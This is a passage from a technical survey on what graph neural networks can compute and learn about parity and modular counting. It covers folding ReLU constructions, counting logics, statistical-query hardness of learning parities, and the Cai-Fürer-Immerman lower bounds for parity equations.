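leaves counts up to 512 unchanged and turns a larger $c$ into $1{,}024 - c$. This folds the number line at 512, and because 1,024 is even, it preserves parity. Further folds at 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 reduce every count from 0 to 1,024 to 0 or 1.

For example, the first fold turns 777 into 247, the third turns 247 into 9, the seventh turns 9 into 7, and the eighth turns 7 into 1. The other folds change nothing. The result is 1, so the count is odd.

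Each fold needs two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-512)$ in the first case, so ten layers with 20 units in total replace the 999 units of a single layer. If we rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 before each fold, every fold becomes the same function, known as the tent map:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Each application of $T$ doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications give 1,024 pieces, and twenty are enough for a million nodes.

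The folding network fails, however, on counts above 1,024. Its first fold turns 1,025 into −1, the next ReLU replaces this with 0, and the network outputs "even" for this and every larger count. It could score perfectly on all graphs with up to 1,024 nodes and do no better than guessing on larger ones.

### One network for all sizes, or one for each

Whether GNNs can express the parity of a count therefore depends on the definition of "express". *Are Targeted Messages More Effective?* (Grohe and Rosenbluth, 2024) calls a task uniformly expressible if one GNN solves it on graphs of every size, and non-uniformly expressible if, for each size $n$, some GNN solves it on graphs with $n$ nodes. Parity is expressible only in the non-uniform sense, where the folding network can have as many layers as $n$ requires.

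*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* contains a construction that avoids the growing depth but needs more units. It uses a unit $\mathrm{lsig}$ that clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. For whole numbers $c$ and $j$,

$$\mathrm{lsig}(c - j + 1) - \mathrm{lsig}(c - j)$$

is 1 if $c = j$ and 0 otherwise. Adding this expression for every odd $j$ up to $n$ gives the parity of $c$, using about $n$ clipping units in one hidden layer.

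This is a list of all the odd counts up to $n$. It fits the account in Rosenbluth (2025), *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, which describes a non-uniform network as a sort of lookup table, in contrast to an algorithm that accepts inputs of any size. Using a separate network for each size also helps only if the aggregator can count. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) finds that, even in the non-uniform setting, sum GNNs are strictly more expressive than mean GNNs, which are strictly more expressive than maximum GNNs.

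Grohe and Rosenbluth note that non-uniform results can still matter in practice, because many applications involve graphs of similar size that are well represented in training, though the size of the network should remain manageable. *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024) therefore studies how many parameters a GNN needs for graphs with at most $n$ nodes. Computing the parity of a count after a readout takes at least $n - 1$ ReLU units with one hidden layer, but only about $2\log_2 n$ with a deeper network that uses folding.

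Size generalisation needs a uniform solution, meaning a single network that works for every graph size. Rosenbluth and colleagues tested what happens when none exists, using a different task. Every leaf of a star held the same number, and the centre had to output it. A mean GNN can solve this task exactly, but no sum GNN can solve it for all sizes and numbers. The researchers trained both kinds on stars with up to 100 leaves and numbers up to 100. On stars with 500 leaves, mean GNNs had relative errors below 0.0001, while sum GNNs had relative errors of about 1 or more, no better than always answering 0.

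### What counting logics can describe

Logic can also describe which counting conditions a GNN can check. The logic C extends first-order logic with statements of the form "at least $n$ nodes have this property", where $n$ is a constant written into the formula. C² is the version with only two variables for nodes. Grohe (2026), in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, reports that a fixed GNN with a global aggregator can compute every graph property expressible in C².

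C cannot express that a node has even degree, because the formula would have to list "exactly 0 neighbours, or exactly 2, or exactly 4" and so on without end. For graphs with at most $n$ nodes, about $n/2$ of these conditions are enough, and the resulting formula is the logical counterpart of the lookup table.

The stronger logic FO+C has variables for numbers and can do arithmetic with them. Grohe and Rosenbluth express even degree with one short formula:

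$$\exists y < \mathrm{ord}\,\big(2 \cdot y = \#x'.\,E(x, x')\big)$$

It states that some number $y$, smaller than the number of nodes, is exactly half the number of neighbours of $x$.

Grohe places the expressive power of fixed GNNs with rational weights and piecewise linear activations strictly between C² and the two-variable version of FO+C. The latter can express whether a node's degree is even, which such GNNs cannot compute. So a logic that can describe everything a GNN does may also express properties that the GNN cannot check.

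Comparisons of counts lie between thresholds and residues. One linear comparison is whether a node has as many blue neighbours as green ones. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin, 2026) extends earlier work on linear conditions to polynomial ones, such as whether the number of red nodes times the number of blue nodes is at most the square of the number of green nodes.

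Their construction multiplies counts by repeatedly averaging over all nodes. In a graph with ten nodes, of which two are red, three blue and four green, the average of the red marks is 0.2. If each blue node keeps this 0.2 and every other node holds 0, the next average is 0.06, or $(2 \times 3)/10^2$. The same steps for the green nodes give 0.16, or $4^2/10^2$. Since 0.06 is smaller than 0.16, the condition holds.

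The margin shrinks as the graph grows. If the two sides of this condition differ by 1 in a graph with 1,000 nodes, the averages differ by a millionth. Conditions that mix products with single counts also need a marked node. For conditions on a node's neighbours, Sälzer and colleagues make further assumptions, such as that every node has the same number of neighbours.

| Condition | Example | One fixed GNN for all sizes |
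|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least three marked neighbours | Yes |
| Linear comparison | As many blue neighbours as green ones | Yes |
| Polynomial comparison of global counts | Red × blue ≤ green² | Yes, with a shrinking margin |
| Residue | An even number of neighbours | No, with ReLU and a fixed number of rounds |

The logic of Sälzer and colleagues combines polynomial inequalities with "and" and "not", but it has no condition for divisibility. Once a count is large enough, any such combination of inequalities about that count alone is either always true or always false, so none can express parity. This does not by itself limit GNNs. The impossibility in the last row comes from the argument about stars.

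### Repeating a step, or adding one label at a time

A recurrent network can keep its weights fixed and run for longer on larger counts. The step

$$c \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(c) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-2)$$

subtracts 2 from every whole number from 2 upwards and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Repeating it 500 times reduces 1,000 to 0, and any extra repetitions do no harm. Three units are thus enough for every count if the number of repetitions can grow with it. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which assumes a fixed number of rounds. Grohe points out that the general theorem on recurrent GNNs, which he proved with Rosenbluth, needs numbers of unlimited precision, even for yes-or-no questions. For parity, the state only has to hold the count exactly, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.

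The network can also avoid large counts by adding one bit at a time and keeping only the residue. The sum $s$ of the old parity and the next bit is 0, 1 or 2, and $s - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ gives the new parity. Two units do this correctly for any number of bits, but the network needs an order in which to add the bits.

A rooted tree supplies only part of this order. If the root has 1,000 children and a sum aggregator adds their bits in one round, the root receives a number between 0 and 1,000 and must still compute its remainder. The instructions for summing along a tree avoided this problem because the theorem of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues limits the number of neighbours and keeps their messages in separate slots. Without such a limit, the children could send their messages one after another, but this would take more rounds.

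### Periodic activations

A periodic activation removes the need for a growing number of pieces, because the function itself repeats forever. For parity, one unit is enough: $\cos(\pi c)$ is 1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. For residues mod $p$, two units can place the count on a circle, using $\cos(2\pi c/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi c/p)$. The output layer then gives each possible residue $\ell$ the score

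$$\cos\frac{2\pi c}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi \ell}{p} + \sin\frac{2\pi c}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi \ell}{p} = \cos\frac{2\pi(c-\ell)}{p}$$

which is highest for the correct residue. With $p = 5$ and $c = 17$, residue 2 scores 1, residues 1 and 3 score about 0.31, and residues 0 and 4 score about −0.81.

Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine units with biases are enough to compute modular sums of any number of labels. Their network takes as input the number of times each label occurs, which a sum readout produces if each node's state has a separate entry for each label and marks the node's own.

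They also prove limits for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. To add $n$ labels mod $p$, such a network needs at least $(n-p)/(p+2)$ units. For parity with 1,000 labels, this bound is 250 units, weaker than the 999 from counting bends. The same network also cannot be correct for two label counts with different remainders mod $p$. Without biases, multiplying all inputs by the same positive number does not change which output is highest, so three nodes labelled 1 and four nodes labelled 1 get the same answer. Adding biases removes this restriction but does not make a fixed ReLU network correct for all counts.

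Huang and Li trained networks on sums of 2 to 19 labels and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, sine networks remained almost perfect on much longer sums, and biases made this success more robust. ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and soon fell to chance accuracy on longer sums. All the networks received the label counts directly, so the experiment tests the step after a readout, not message passing.

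Using a sine builds in the fact that the answer repeats, but training still has to find the right frequency. Huang and Li note that a single sine unit with a free frequency can fit any yes-or-no labels on some arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers, so fitting the training data does not by itself guarantee the right rule. The effect of a small frequency error also grows with the count. If the frequency in $\cos(\pi c)$ is 0.1 per cent too high, the network gets every count below 500 right but every count just above 500 wrong.

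## Parity and gradient descent: why training misses a solution that exists

For graphs of limited size, a small ReLU network can compute the parity of a count exactly, but training often fails to find the weights that do so. Theory explains this failure best for task (c), the parity of a count over a hidden selection of nodes, where the learner has to work out which nodes are selected.

### Learning from averages

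Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to an average over examples. If the network outputs $N_\theta(x)$ for input $x$, the correct answer is $y$, and training minimises half the squared error, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[N_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x)\big]$$

Only the second term contains the correct answers. It measures how strongly they correlate with the effect of each weight on the output.

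Kiani and colleagues therefore analyse gradient descent in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. A learner in this model chooses a function of $x$ and $y$ with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data with an error of up to $\tau$, the tolerance. It never receives individual examples. The difficulty of learning is the number of these queries the learner needs. The tolerance represents sampling error. An average over $N$ random examples is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

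Parity gives such a learner almost no useful information. Suppose three bits A, B and C are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden selection is A and B. The table compares the correct answer with three wrong guesses.

| A, B, C | Correct: A and B | Guess: A, B and C | Guess: A | Guess: B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
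| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each wrong guess matches the correct answer on exactly four of the eight inputs, the same as random guessing would on average. The first guess includes only one bit too many, but neither this nor which bit to drop can be inferred from its score.

The same happens with any number of bits. Adding two parities mod 2 cancels the bits they share and leaves the parity of the bits that are in only one selection. If the selections differ, this remaining parity is 1 for exactly half of all inputs, so the two original parities are uncorrelated. An ordinary count would be much easier to learn, because each selected bit would correlate with the answer on its own and the learner could find the bits one at a time.

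With $d$ bits there are $2^d$ possible selections. Write the parity of selection $S$ as $p_S(x)$, with values −1 and 1. Because all these functions are uncorrelated, any function $q$ with values between −1 and 1 satisfies

$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[q(x)\,p_S(x)]\big)^2 \le 1$$

Therefore, at most $1/\tau^2$ selections can correlate with $q$ by more than $\tau$. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, a query can detect at most a million of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ selections. The learner may receive the same uninformative reply for all the others, so checking every selection takes about $10^{24}$ queries.

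Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, restate Kearns's theorem that no statistical query learner can efficiently learn the parities of unknown subsets. Gradient descent on the full data therefore cannot learn them in a number of steps polynomial in $d$. They note that later work extended this limit to training on mini-batches, if the batches are not too small and the gradients not too precise. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the same limit for gradient methods with finite precision.

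The examples themselves contain enough information. Let $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ be 1 for each bit in the hidden selection and 0 otherwise. Three examples from the table give three equations mod 2:

- Input 1, 0, 1 with answer 1 gives $s_A + s_C = 1$.
- Input 1, 1, 0 with answer 0 gives $s_A + s_B = 0$.
- Input 1, 1, 1 with answer 0 gives $s_A + s_B + s_C = 0$.

The last two equations give $s_C = 0$, so $s_A = 1$ and $s_B = 1$. This method is Gaussian elimination. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that for $d$ bits it needs only a number of examples proportional to $d$. It works because it combines individual examples exactly, which a learner that receives only noisy averages cannot do. They also cite work showing that gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its starting weights are specially designed to make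 training simulate Gaussian elimination. The limit therefore applies to gradient training as people normally use it, but not to every version.

Networks can learn parity in practice when it depends on only a few input bits, even when those bits are not identified in advance. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard networks can learn the parity of $k$ hidden bits out of $d$ from roughly $d^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 100$, this is on the order of $10^4$ examples for three hidden bits and $10^{18}$ for ten.

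### Hiding the selection in node degrees

Because the nodes of a GNN usually have no names, Kiani and colleagues hide a set $S$ of degrees instead of a set of named bits. Their functions $g_{S,b}$, introduced under task (c), give the parity of the number of nodes whose degree is in $S$, flipped if the hidden bit $b$ is 1.

A small GNN can recover the degree counts it needs because a sum readout of the node degrees $d_v$ can provide the totals

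$$R_j = \sum_v \mathrm{ReLU}(d_v - j)$$

for different thresholds $j$. The number of nodes with degree $k$ is then $R_{k-1} - 2R_k + R_{k+1}$. On the five-node path, where the degrees are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the totals are $R_0 = 8$, $R_1 = 3$ and $R_2 = 0$. The number of nodes with degree 1 is therefore $8 - 6 + 0 = 2$. For $n$ nodes, the message-passing layer and the hidden layer after the readout each need about $n$ units.

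The theorem concerns random directed graphs in which every possible edge, including an edge from a node to itself, is present with probability one half. A node's degree is its number of outgoing edges. Kiani and colleagues prove that any statistical query learner that can learn every $g_{S,b}$ with an error rate below one quarter needs at least on the order of

$$\tau^2 \exp\big(n^{c}\big)$$

queries, for some constant $c > 0$.

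The proof shows that the parities of the degree counts behave like random bits. Degrees cluster around $n/2$. In a graph with 100 nodes, for example, degrees 49, 50 and 51 each occur at about 8 nodes. Each of these counts is odd about half the time, and this remains nearly true when the other counts are known. About $n^p$ degrees have such counts, for some $p$ below one half. A hidden set of degrees therefore selects from about $n^p$ almost independent random bits, which leads back to the parity problem with named bits.

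The bound covers all statistical query learners, so adding rounds or improving the aggregator would not avoid it. But it applies to the family as a whole, and some members are easy. If $S$ is empty, for example, the answer is always $b$. The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to predict how many queries a graph of a given size requires.

### A network that could not fit 225 graphs

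Kiani and colleagues tested the task on random graphs with 15 nodes. They drew a hidden set of seven degrees and a hidden bit at random, then trained a network on 225 graphs. The network was larger than the task requires, with three rounds of message passing, 32 numbers per node, an average readout and a two-layer ReLU network of width 64. On average over five runs, it failed to fit even the training graphs.

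A smaller network, with one round and one hidden layer after the readout, gave similar results. So did three optimisers, each tested in ten runs with learning rates from a tenth to ten times the default. The average readout preserved the counts, because every graph had 15 nodes, so the sum was always 15 times the average.

The training set almost certainly contained enough information. There are only 12,870 ways to choose seven of the 15 degrees plus a hidden bit, and a computer can quickly check each one against all 225 graphs.

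The theorem does not fully explain this result. It limits performance on new graphs, but a network could in principle memorise 225 answers without learning the rule. Failure to fit the training graphs therefore points to an additional difficulty in training. One possible cause is that random graphs of this size have similar averages after message passing, which would make them hard to tell apart.

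### When the selection is known

The theorem depends on the learner not knowing $S$. If it knew $S$, it would only have to learn the bit $b$. Kiani and colleagues similarly argue that functions of the number of 1s among $k$ unknown bits are hard to learn largely because the learner has to find those bits.

Task (b), the sum of all node labels mod $m$, includes every node, so it has no hidden selection. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the parity of all labels is hard to learn, although both tasks are called parity.

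For functions of $n$ bits that depend only on the number of 1s, the same paper's bound on the number of queries required grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and is below 30 for 1,000 bits. If the bits lie on a ring and the function only has to stay the same when the ring is rotated, the bound is on the order of $2^n/n$, which is more than 50,000 for 20 bits.

A simple method solves this task, although a low lower bound alone does not prove that a task is easy. The learner can ask for the average answer at each possible count, which takes at most $n + 1$ queries, and ignore counts that almost never occur. If the learner is told that the function is the parity of all the bits, it needs no queries.

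A sum readout gives a GNN the same advantage. Once the network has counted the marked nodes, one training graph with seven marks supplies the answer for every other graph with seven marks. Graphs with up to 64 nodes have only 65 possible counts to learn. This does not help with counts above 64, which do not appear in the training data.

### Starting weights

Plain networks, which have a separate weight for each input bit, often fail to learn the parity of all bits. In *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019) trained networks with one hidden layer on 20-bit inputs. Starting from random weights, the networks could fit a small training set but were wrong about half the time on new inputs. With more training data, they had difficulty fitting even the training set.

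The same design succeeded when every hidden unit started with equal weights on all bits. The hidden layer's output then depends only on the number of 1s in the input, so the $2^n$ inputs produce only $n + 1$ different patterns. Nachum and Yehudayoff prove that gradient descent from this starting point can learn any yes-or-no function of the count, using a number of examples proportional to $n$.

Statistical queries cannot explain why training from random weights fails, because only one function is involved. Shoshani and Shamir trace the failure to the correlation between parity and each hidden unit. With three bits, written as −1 and 1, a unit computes the majority if it weights them equally and switches on when their sum is positive. It matches the parity of all three bits on two of the eight inputs, and its opposite matches on six, so training has a signal. If the weights are 3, 1 and 1,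 the first bit alone determines the unit's output, which matches the parity on exactly four inputs and is therefore uncorrelated with it.

With more bits, random weights almost always lose the signal. Shoshani and Shamir prove that, for weights drawn from a normal distribution, the average squared correlation with the parity of $|S|$ bits is less than $6e^{-|S|/4}$. For 100 bits, a typical correlation is therefore smaller than $10^{-5}$. If the weights are equal and the parity covers all the bits, the correlation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{|S|}$.

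They use this to prove that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and normally distributed starting weights needs exponentially many steps to make meaningful progress on any fixed parity over enough bits. The proof covers a simplified loss and gradient descent with added random noise, and its constants are loose. The parity has to cover at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with network size and the number of steps. Even if that logarithm is only 10, the theorem starts at 720 bits, whereas training failed at 20 bits in Nachum and Yehudayoff's experiments.

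Abbe and colleagues show that whether a network learns parity depends strongly on its starting weights. If each first-layer weight starts at either 1 or −1 at random, a ReLU network can learn the parity of all $d$ bits in a single gradient step over the full data, using a number of hidden units that grows as $d^4$. A weight of −1 flips a bit, which only changes the sign of the parity, so each unit still gives every bit equal influence. Learning still works if these weights vary randomly by about $1/d$, but it fails if they are normally distributed.

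A GNN with a sum readout avoids this obstacle by design. If it reads the labels directly, its shared weights treat every node alike from initialization onward. It must still learn parity from a single count, and standard networks can fail at that too, as Huang and Li's ReLU networks did on modular sums.

### Flat regions in a tree

Without a readout, a network has to combine the labels gradually, for example along a rooted tree. Furman and colleagues study a related model, the tree tensor network. In its binary form, each node uses a small table of adjustable numbers to combine two inputs into one output. Unlike in a GNN, each node has its own table. If every table performs addition mod 2, the root computes the parity of all the bits.

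At a local minimum, every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. Furman and colleagues prove that in their model, every local minimum is a perfect solution if the network can express the target and the weights are no larger than necessary for the function they compute, so training can't get stuck at an imperfect one.

The loss can still be extremely flat. If every number in every table is ½, the network outputs ½ for both possible answers, whatever the input. For parity over $n$ bits, moving a small distance $r$ from this point lowers the loss by at most

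$$C\, r^{\,n/2+1}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $r$. With 64 bits and $r = 0.1$, the improvement is at most $C \times 10^{-33}$. The parity of all bits correlates only with functions that depend on every bit, so all 32 tables at the bottom of the tree have to change together. The improvement is then a product of at least that many small changes.

In this example, the network has the complete selection and a suitable tree, but the final answer provides almost no signal for improving any single table. But the theorem covers only the area around one point, and does not show that training from ordinary starting weights gets stuck there.

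### The globality degree

Statistical query bounds usually apply to whole families of functions. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure for a single task, the globality degree. It concerns transformers, which read their input as a sequence of tokens. The degree is the smallest number $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

$$I\big(X[S], \hat P_X;\, Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

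for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Here $X[S]$ stands for the tokens at the chosen positions, $\hat P_X$ is the histogram of all tokens in the input, and $Y$ is the correct answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the tokens and the histogram reduce uncertainty about the answer. The definition therefore asks how many tokens a learner must combine, in addition to the overall counts, before it has a usable clue.

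The parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ has degree $k$ if $k$ is at most $n/2$, because any group of fewer than $k$ bits gives no information about the parity. The parity of all $n$ bits has the lowest possible degree, because the histogram gives the number of 1s.

The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with $2n$ nodes, which form either one cycle or two separate cycles of equal length. The network must decide whether two given nodes are connected. These nodes are $n$ steps apart if there is one cycle, and in different cycles if there are two. Any $n - 1$ edges have the same distribution in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. For $n = 3$, the graphs are a ring of six nodes and two triangles, the pair that a GNN without extra information cannot tell apart.

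Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task. The number of training steps needed rose steeply with $n$. The smallest model failed at $n = 7$ and above, even after 100,000 steps with 512 new graphs each (about 51 million graphs). By contrast, on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer exceeded 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it used the number of edges at each node as a shortcut, since nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected.

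They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture excludes some unusual input distributions, such as those in which one input is so common that memorising it is enough to beat guessing.

The proof covers only part of this, for one variant of the task. In that variant, each graph is either one cycle of $3n$ nodes or three cycles of $n$ nodes, and the network has to decide whether three given nodes share a cycle. The proof shows that a transformer of polynomial size with random starting weights does not learn to beat guessing by a useful margin in polynomially many steps of gradient descent.

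Globality degree does not carry over to GNNs. The cycle task is difficult for a transformer partly because it receives the edges as a list and has to piece them together, whereas a GNN sends messages along those edges. If one of the two nodes is marked as the source, the task becomes reachability, which a maximum aggregator solves in $n$ rounds. The parity of all labels has the lowest globality degree, but it is a global task for a GNN without a readout because no part of the network supplies the histogram.

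Writing down intermediate results can lower the globality degree, because each step of a running parity depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Inductive scratchpads extend this idea.

### Modular addition of two numbers

Small networks can learn to add two numbers mod $p$. They often memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking.

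*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* trains networks to predict $x + y$ mod $p$ from $x$ and $y$. There are $p^2$ possible input pairs, or 529 for $p = 23$. The networks train on some of these pairs and have to predict the answers for the rest.

After training, the network's vectors for the residues lie approximately on a circle when projected onto the two directions in which they vary most. Further pairs of directions show more circles, which together form a closed helix. The solution with sines and cosines also places residues on a circle, but here the network learned this arrangement without a periodic activation.

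Researchers disagree about why networks move from memorising to generalising. One explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. But a two-layer network trained on 80 per cent of the table reached perfect accuracy on the rest without any such penalty.

The paper instead attributes generalisation to the symmetries of addition, such as $x + y = y + x$. In 20 runs per task, networks generalised once their violations of these symmetries fell below a certain level. This doesn't show that the symmetries cause generalisation, because any network that adds correctly will satisfy them. The stronger evidence is that networks generalised sooner when training encouraged the symmetries.

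Grokking can also occur when the parity depends on a hidden selection of bits, if that selection is small. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the parity of a few secret bits as a test case for speeding up grokking. For large selections, training for longer is impractical because the number of steps needed grows too quickly with the selection's size.

Modular addition of two numbers avoids most of the obstacles to learning parity. The answer always depends on both inputs, and each residue appears in many training examples. The addition table is also small enough for training to cover much of it, whereas a 64-bit input has $2^{64}$ possible values.

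No test question is longer than the training questions, so success does not imply that the network can add more numbers. Task (a) and summing labels from the leaves of a rooted tree to its root both use the same two-number addition, but the table of sums does not specify which numbers to add at each step.

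## Equations mod 2 on a graph: a limit that more rounds do not remove

A readout can compute the parity of all node labels by taking the remainder of a single count. Task (d) generally can't be reduced this way, because it asks whether one assignment of bits can satisfy many sums at once. On some systems of equations, every network that sees no node names fails, whatever its weights and however many rounds it runs, even if it keeps a state for every pair of nodes.

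### Four nodes and six unknown bits

In the complete graph with nodes A, B, C and D, every node has an edge to each of the other three. Each of the six edges carries an unknown bit, and each node's charge is the required sum, mod 2, of the bits on its three edges. Suppose A has charge 1 and the other nodes have charge 0:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & x_{AB} + x_{AC} + x_{AD} = 1\\
\text{B:}\quad & x_{AB} + x_{BC} + x_{BD} = 0\\
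\text{C:}\quad & x_{AC} + x_{BC} + x_{CD} = 0\\
\text{D:}\quad & x_{AD} + x_{BD} + x_{CD} = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Every edge has two ends, so every unknown appears in exactly two equations. Adding all four equations mod 2 therefore gives 0 on the left, but the charges on the right add up to 1, so the system has no solution.

Any three of the equations have a solution, so the contradiction appears only when all four are taken together. Without A's equation, all six bits can be 0. Without D's, $x_{AD}$ can be 1 and the rest 0. The same works for B with $x_{AB}$ and for C with $x_{AC}$.

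The odd charge has no fixed location either. If we replace $x_{AD}$ everywhere by its opposite, A's charge becomes 0 and D's becomes 1. Each such replacement changes two charges, so replacements can move the odd charge to any node but never remove it.

Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction quickly. Adding A's and B's equations cancels $x_{AB}$, and adding C's then cancels $x_{AC}$ and $x_{BC}$, which leaves

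$$x_{AD} + x_{BD} + x_{CD} = 1$$

This contradicts D's equation. For 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, the method needs at most about a billion single-bit additions, which a laptop can do easily. The problem is therefore not computationally hard.

The intermediate equations can become long, though. Adding the equations for a set of nodes leaves exactly the unknowns on edges that lead out of the set. For A and B, four unknowns remain. In a square grid of 100 by 100 nodes, each equation has at most four unknowns, but once we have added half of them, the sum has at least 100. A method that records facts about only a few unknowns at a time cannot store such an equation.

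### Checking a few variables at a time

Local consistency checking is a method of this kind. It applies to constraint problems, in which every variable must take a value from a finite set so that all the constraints hold. The most important version works with pairs of variables. It rules out the combination $x = a$, $y = b$ if some third variable $z$ has no value compatible with both. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and outputs "no" if some pair of variables has no combination left.

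Two-colouring a ring of five nodes shows how this works. If nodes 1 and 3 had different colours, node 2 between them would have no colour left, so the check requires nodes 1 and 3 to match. Nodes 3 and 5 must match for the same reason. So nodes 1 and 5 must also match, but they are neighbours and must differ, which leaves no allowed combination of colours for them. The same reasoning shows that no ring with an odd number of nodes can be two-coloured.

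Pair checking also solves 2-SAT, in which each constraint requires at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false". Here, if $x$ is false, $y$ must be false too. The check links such implications into chains. The constraints have no solution exactly when, for some variable, "true" implies "false" and "false" implies "true".

A class of constraint problems has bounded width if checking groups of variables of some fixed size gives the right answer on every instance, however large. Mohsenvand cites a theorem by Libor Barto that checking pairs of variables through a third is enough for every class with bounded width. Two-colouring and 2-SAT both have bounded width.

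A parity equation with three variables, such as $x + y + z = 1$, rules out no pair of values, because every choice of $x$ and $y$ leaves a suitable value for $z$. Pair checking therefore excludes nothing in the four-node example and wrongly accepts the system. Checking all six unknowns together would reveal the contradiction, but the group size needed grows without limit as graphs get larger.

### Hiding the odd charge

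A network can still take a shortcut on the four-node system by adding up the charges in its input. To prove that a network cannot decide such systems, one has to hide the charges from it.

Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, gave a construction that does this. In one common form, it turns the four-node system into a larger graph:

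- Each unknown becomes two nodes, one for each of its possible values, without a label to show which is 0 and which is 1.
- Each equation becomes four nodes, one for each way of satisfying it. These are 000, 011, 101 and 110 for charge 0, and 100, 010, 001 and 111 for charge 1.
- Each of these four nodes has edges to the three values that it uses.

The resulting graph has 28 nodes and 48 edges, whatever the charges. Nodes representing ways of satisfying an equation always have three neighbours. Each value occurs in two of the four ways of satisfying each of its two equations, so a node representing a value always has four neighbours.

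Colour refinement, a relabelling procedure that distinguishes graphs at least as well as ordinary GNNs can, therefore assigns the same colours whether the total charge is odd or even. Labelling each node with the equation or unknown it belongs to would not help, because the neighbour counts would still match.

Swapping the two value nodes of $x_{AD}$ turns the four nodes for charge 1 at A into the four nodes for charge 0, and does the reverse at D. As in the equations, the odd charge moves from A to D but does not disappear. Lecture slides by Pago state the general rule that, for a connected starting graph, two sets of charges produce the same graph, up to renumbering, exactly when they have the same sum mod 2.

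The 1992 paper settled how many variables a logical formula with counting needs to identify a graph. A formula with $k$ variables can refer to at most $k$ nodes at once, but it can reuse its variables. Two variables correspond to colour refinement, and three to a similar procedure for pairs of nodes. Before the paper, nobody knew whether four variables were enough for every graph. Cai and colleagues proved that the number must grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

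### Why counting does not help

Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar (2007), in *Affine Systems of Equations and Counting Infinitary Logic*, apply this idea to equations. They start from a graph in which every node has three neighbours, and give each edge a separate unknown at each end. Each unknown comes in two copies, which the equations force to have opposite values. Every node has eight equations, one for each way of choosing one copy of each of its three unknowns. Whatever the node's charge, four of these equations have 0 on the right and four have 1, so the charge can't be determined by counting the right-hand sides.

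For every $k$, there are two systems of equations mod 2, one with a solution and one without, that no counting formula with $k$ variables can tell apart, even if the formula is infinitely long. The same is true for equations over any finite Abelian group with at least two elements, which includes equations mod any $m$ greater than 1.

The proof uses a game of cops and robber on the starting graph. The robber stands at the only node where the two systems differ. A formula with $k$ variables can refer to $k$ unknowns at a time, so there are $k$ cops, each standing on the node to which one of these unknowns belongs. To expose the difference, a formula would have to refer to three unknowns at the robber's node at the same time. Before that happens, the robber moves along a path without cops. Swapping the two copies of each unknown along that path moves the odd charge with the robber and changes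 nothing at the nodes where the cops stand.

Whether the robber can escape forever depends on the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and the treewidth of a square grid grows with its side length. The robber can evade $k$ cops if the treewidth is at least $k$, so any fixed number of variables is too few for a sufficiently large and well-connected graph.

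Dawar (2012), in *Linear Algebra in Finite Model Theory*, combines this theorem with later work by Barto and Kozik. Together, the results imply that for any fixed, finite list of allowed constraint types, either Datalog (a simple language of if-then rules) can solve the resulting problem or no counting logic with a fixed number of variables can. So when local checks cannot solve a constraint problem of this kind, adding counting does not solve it either.

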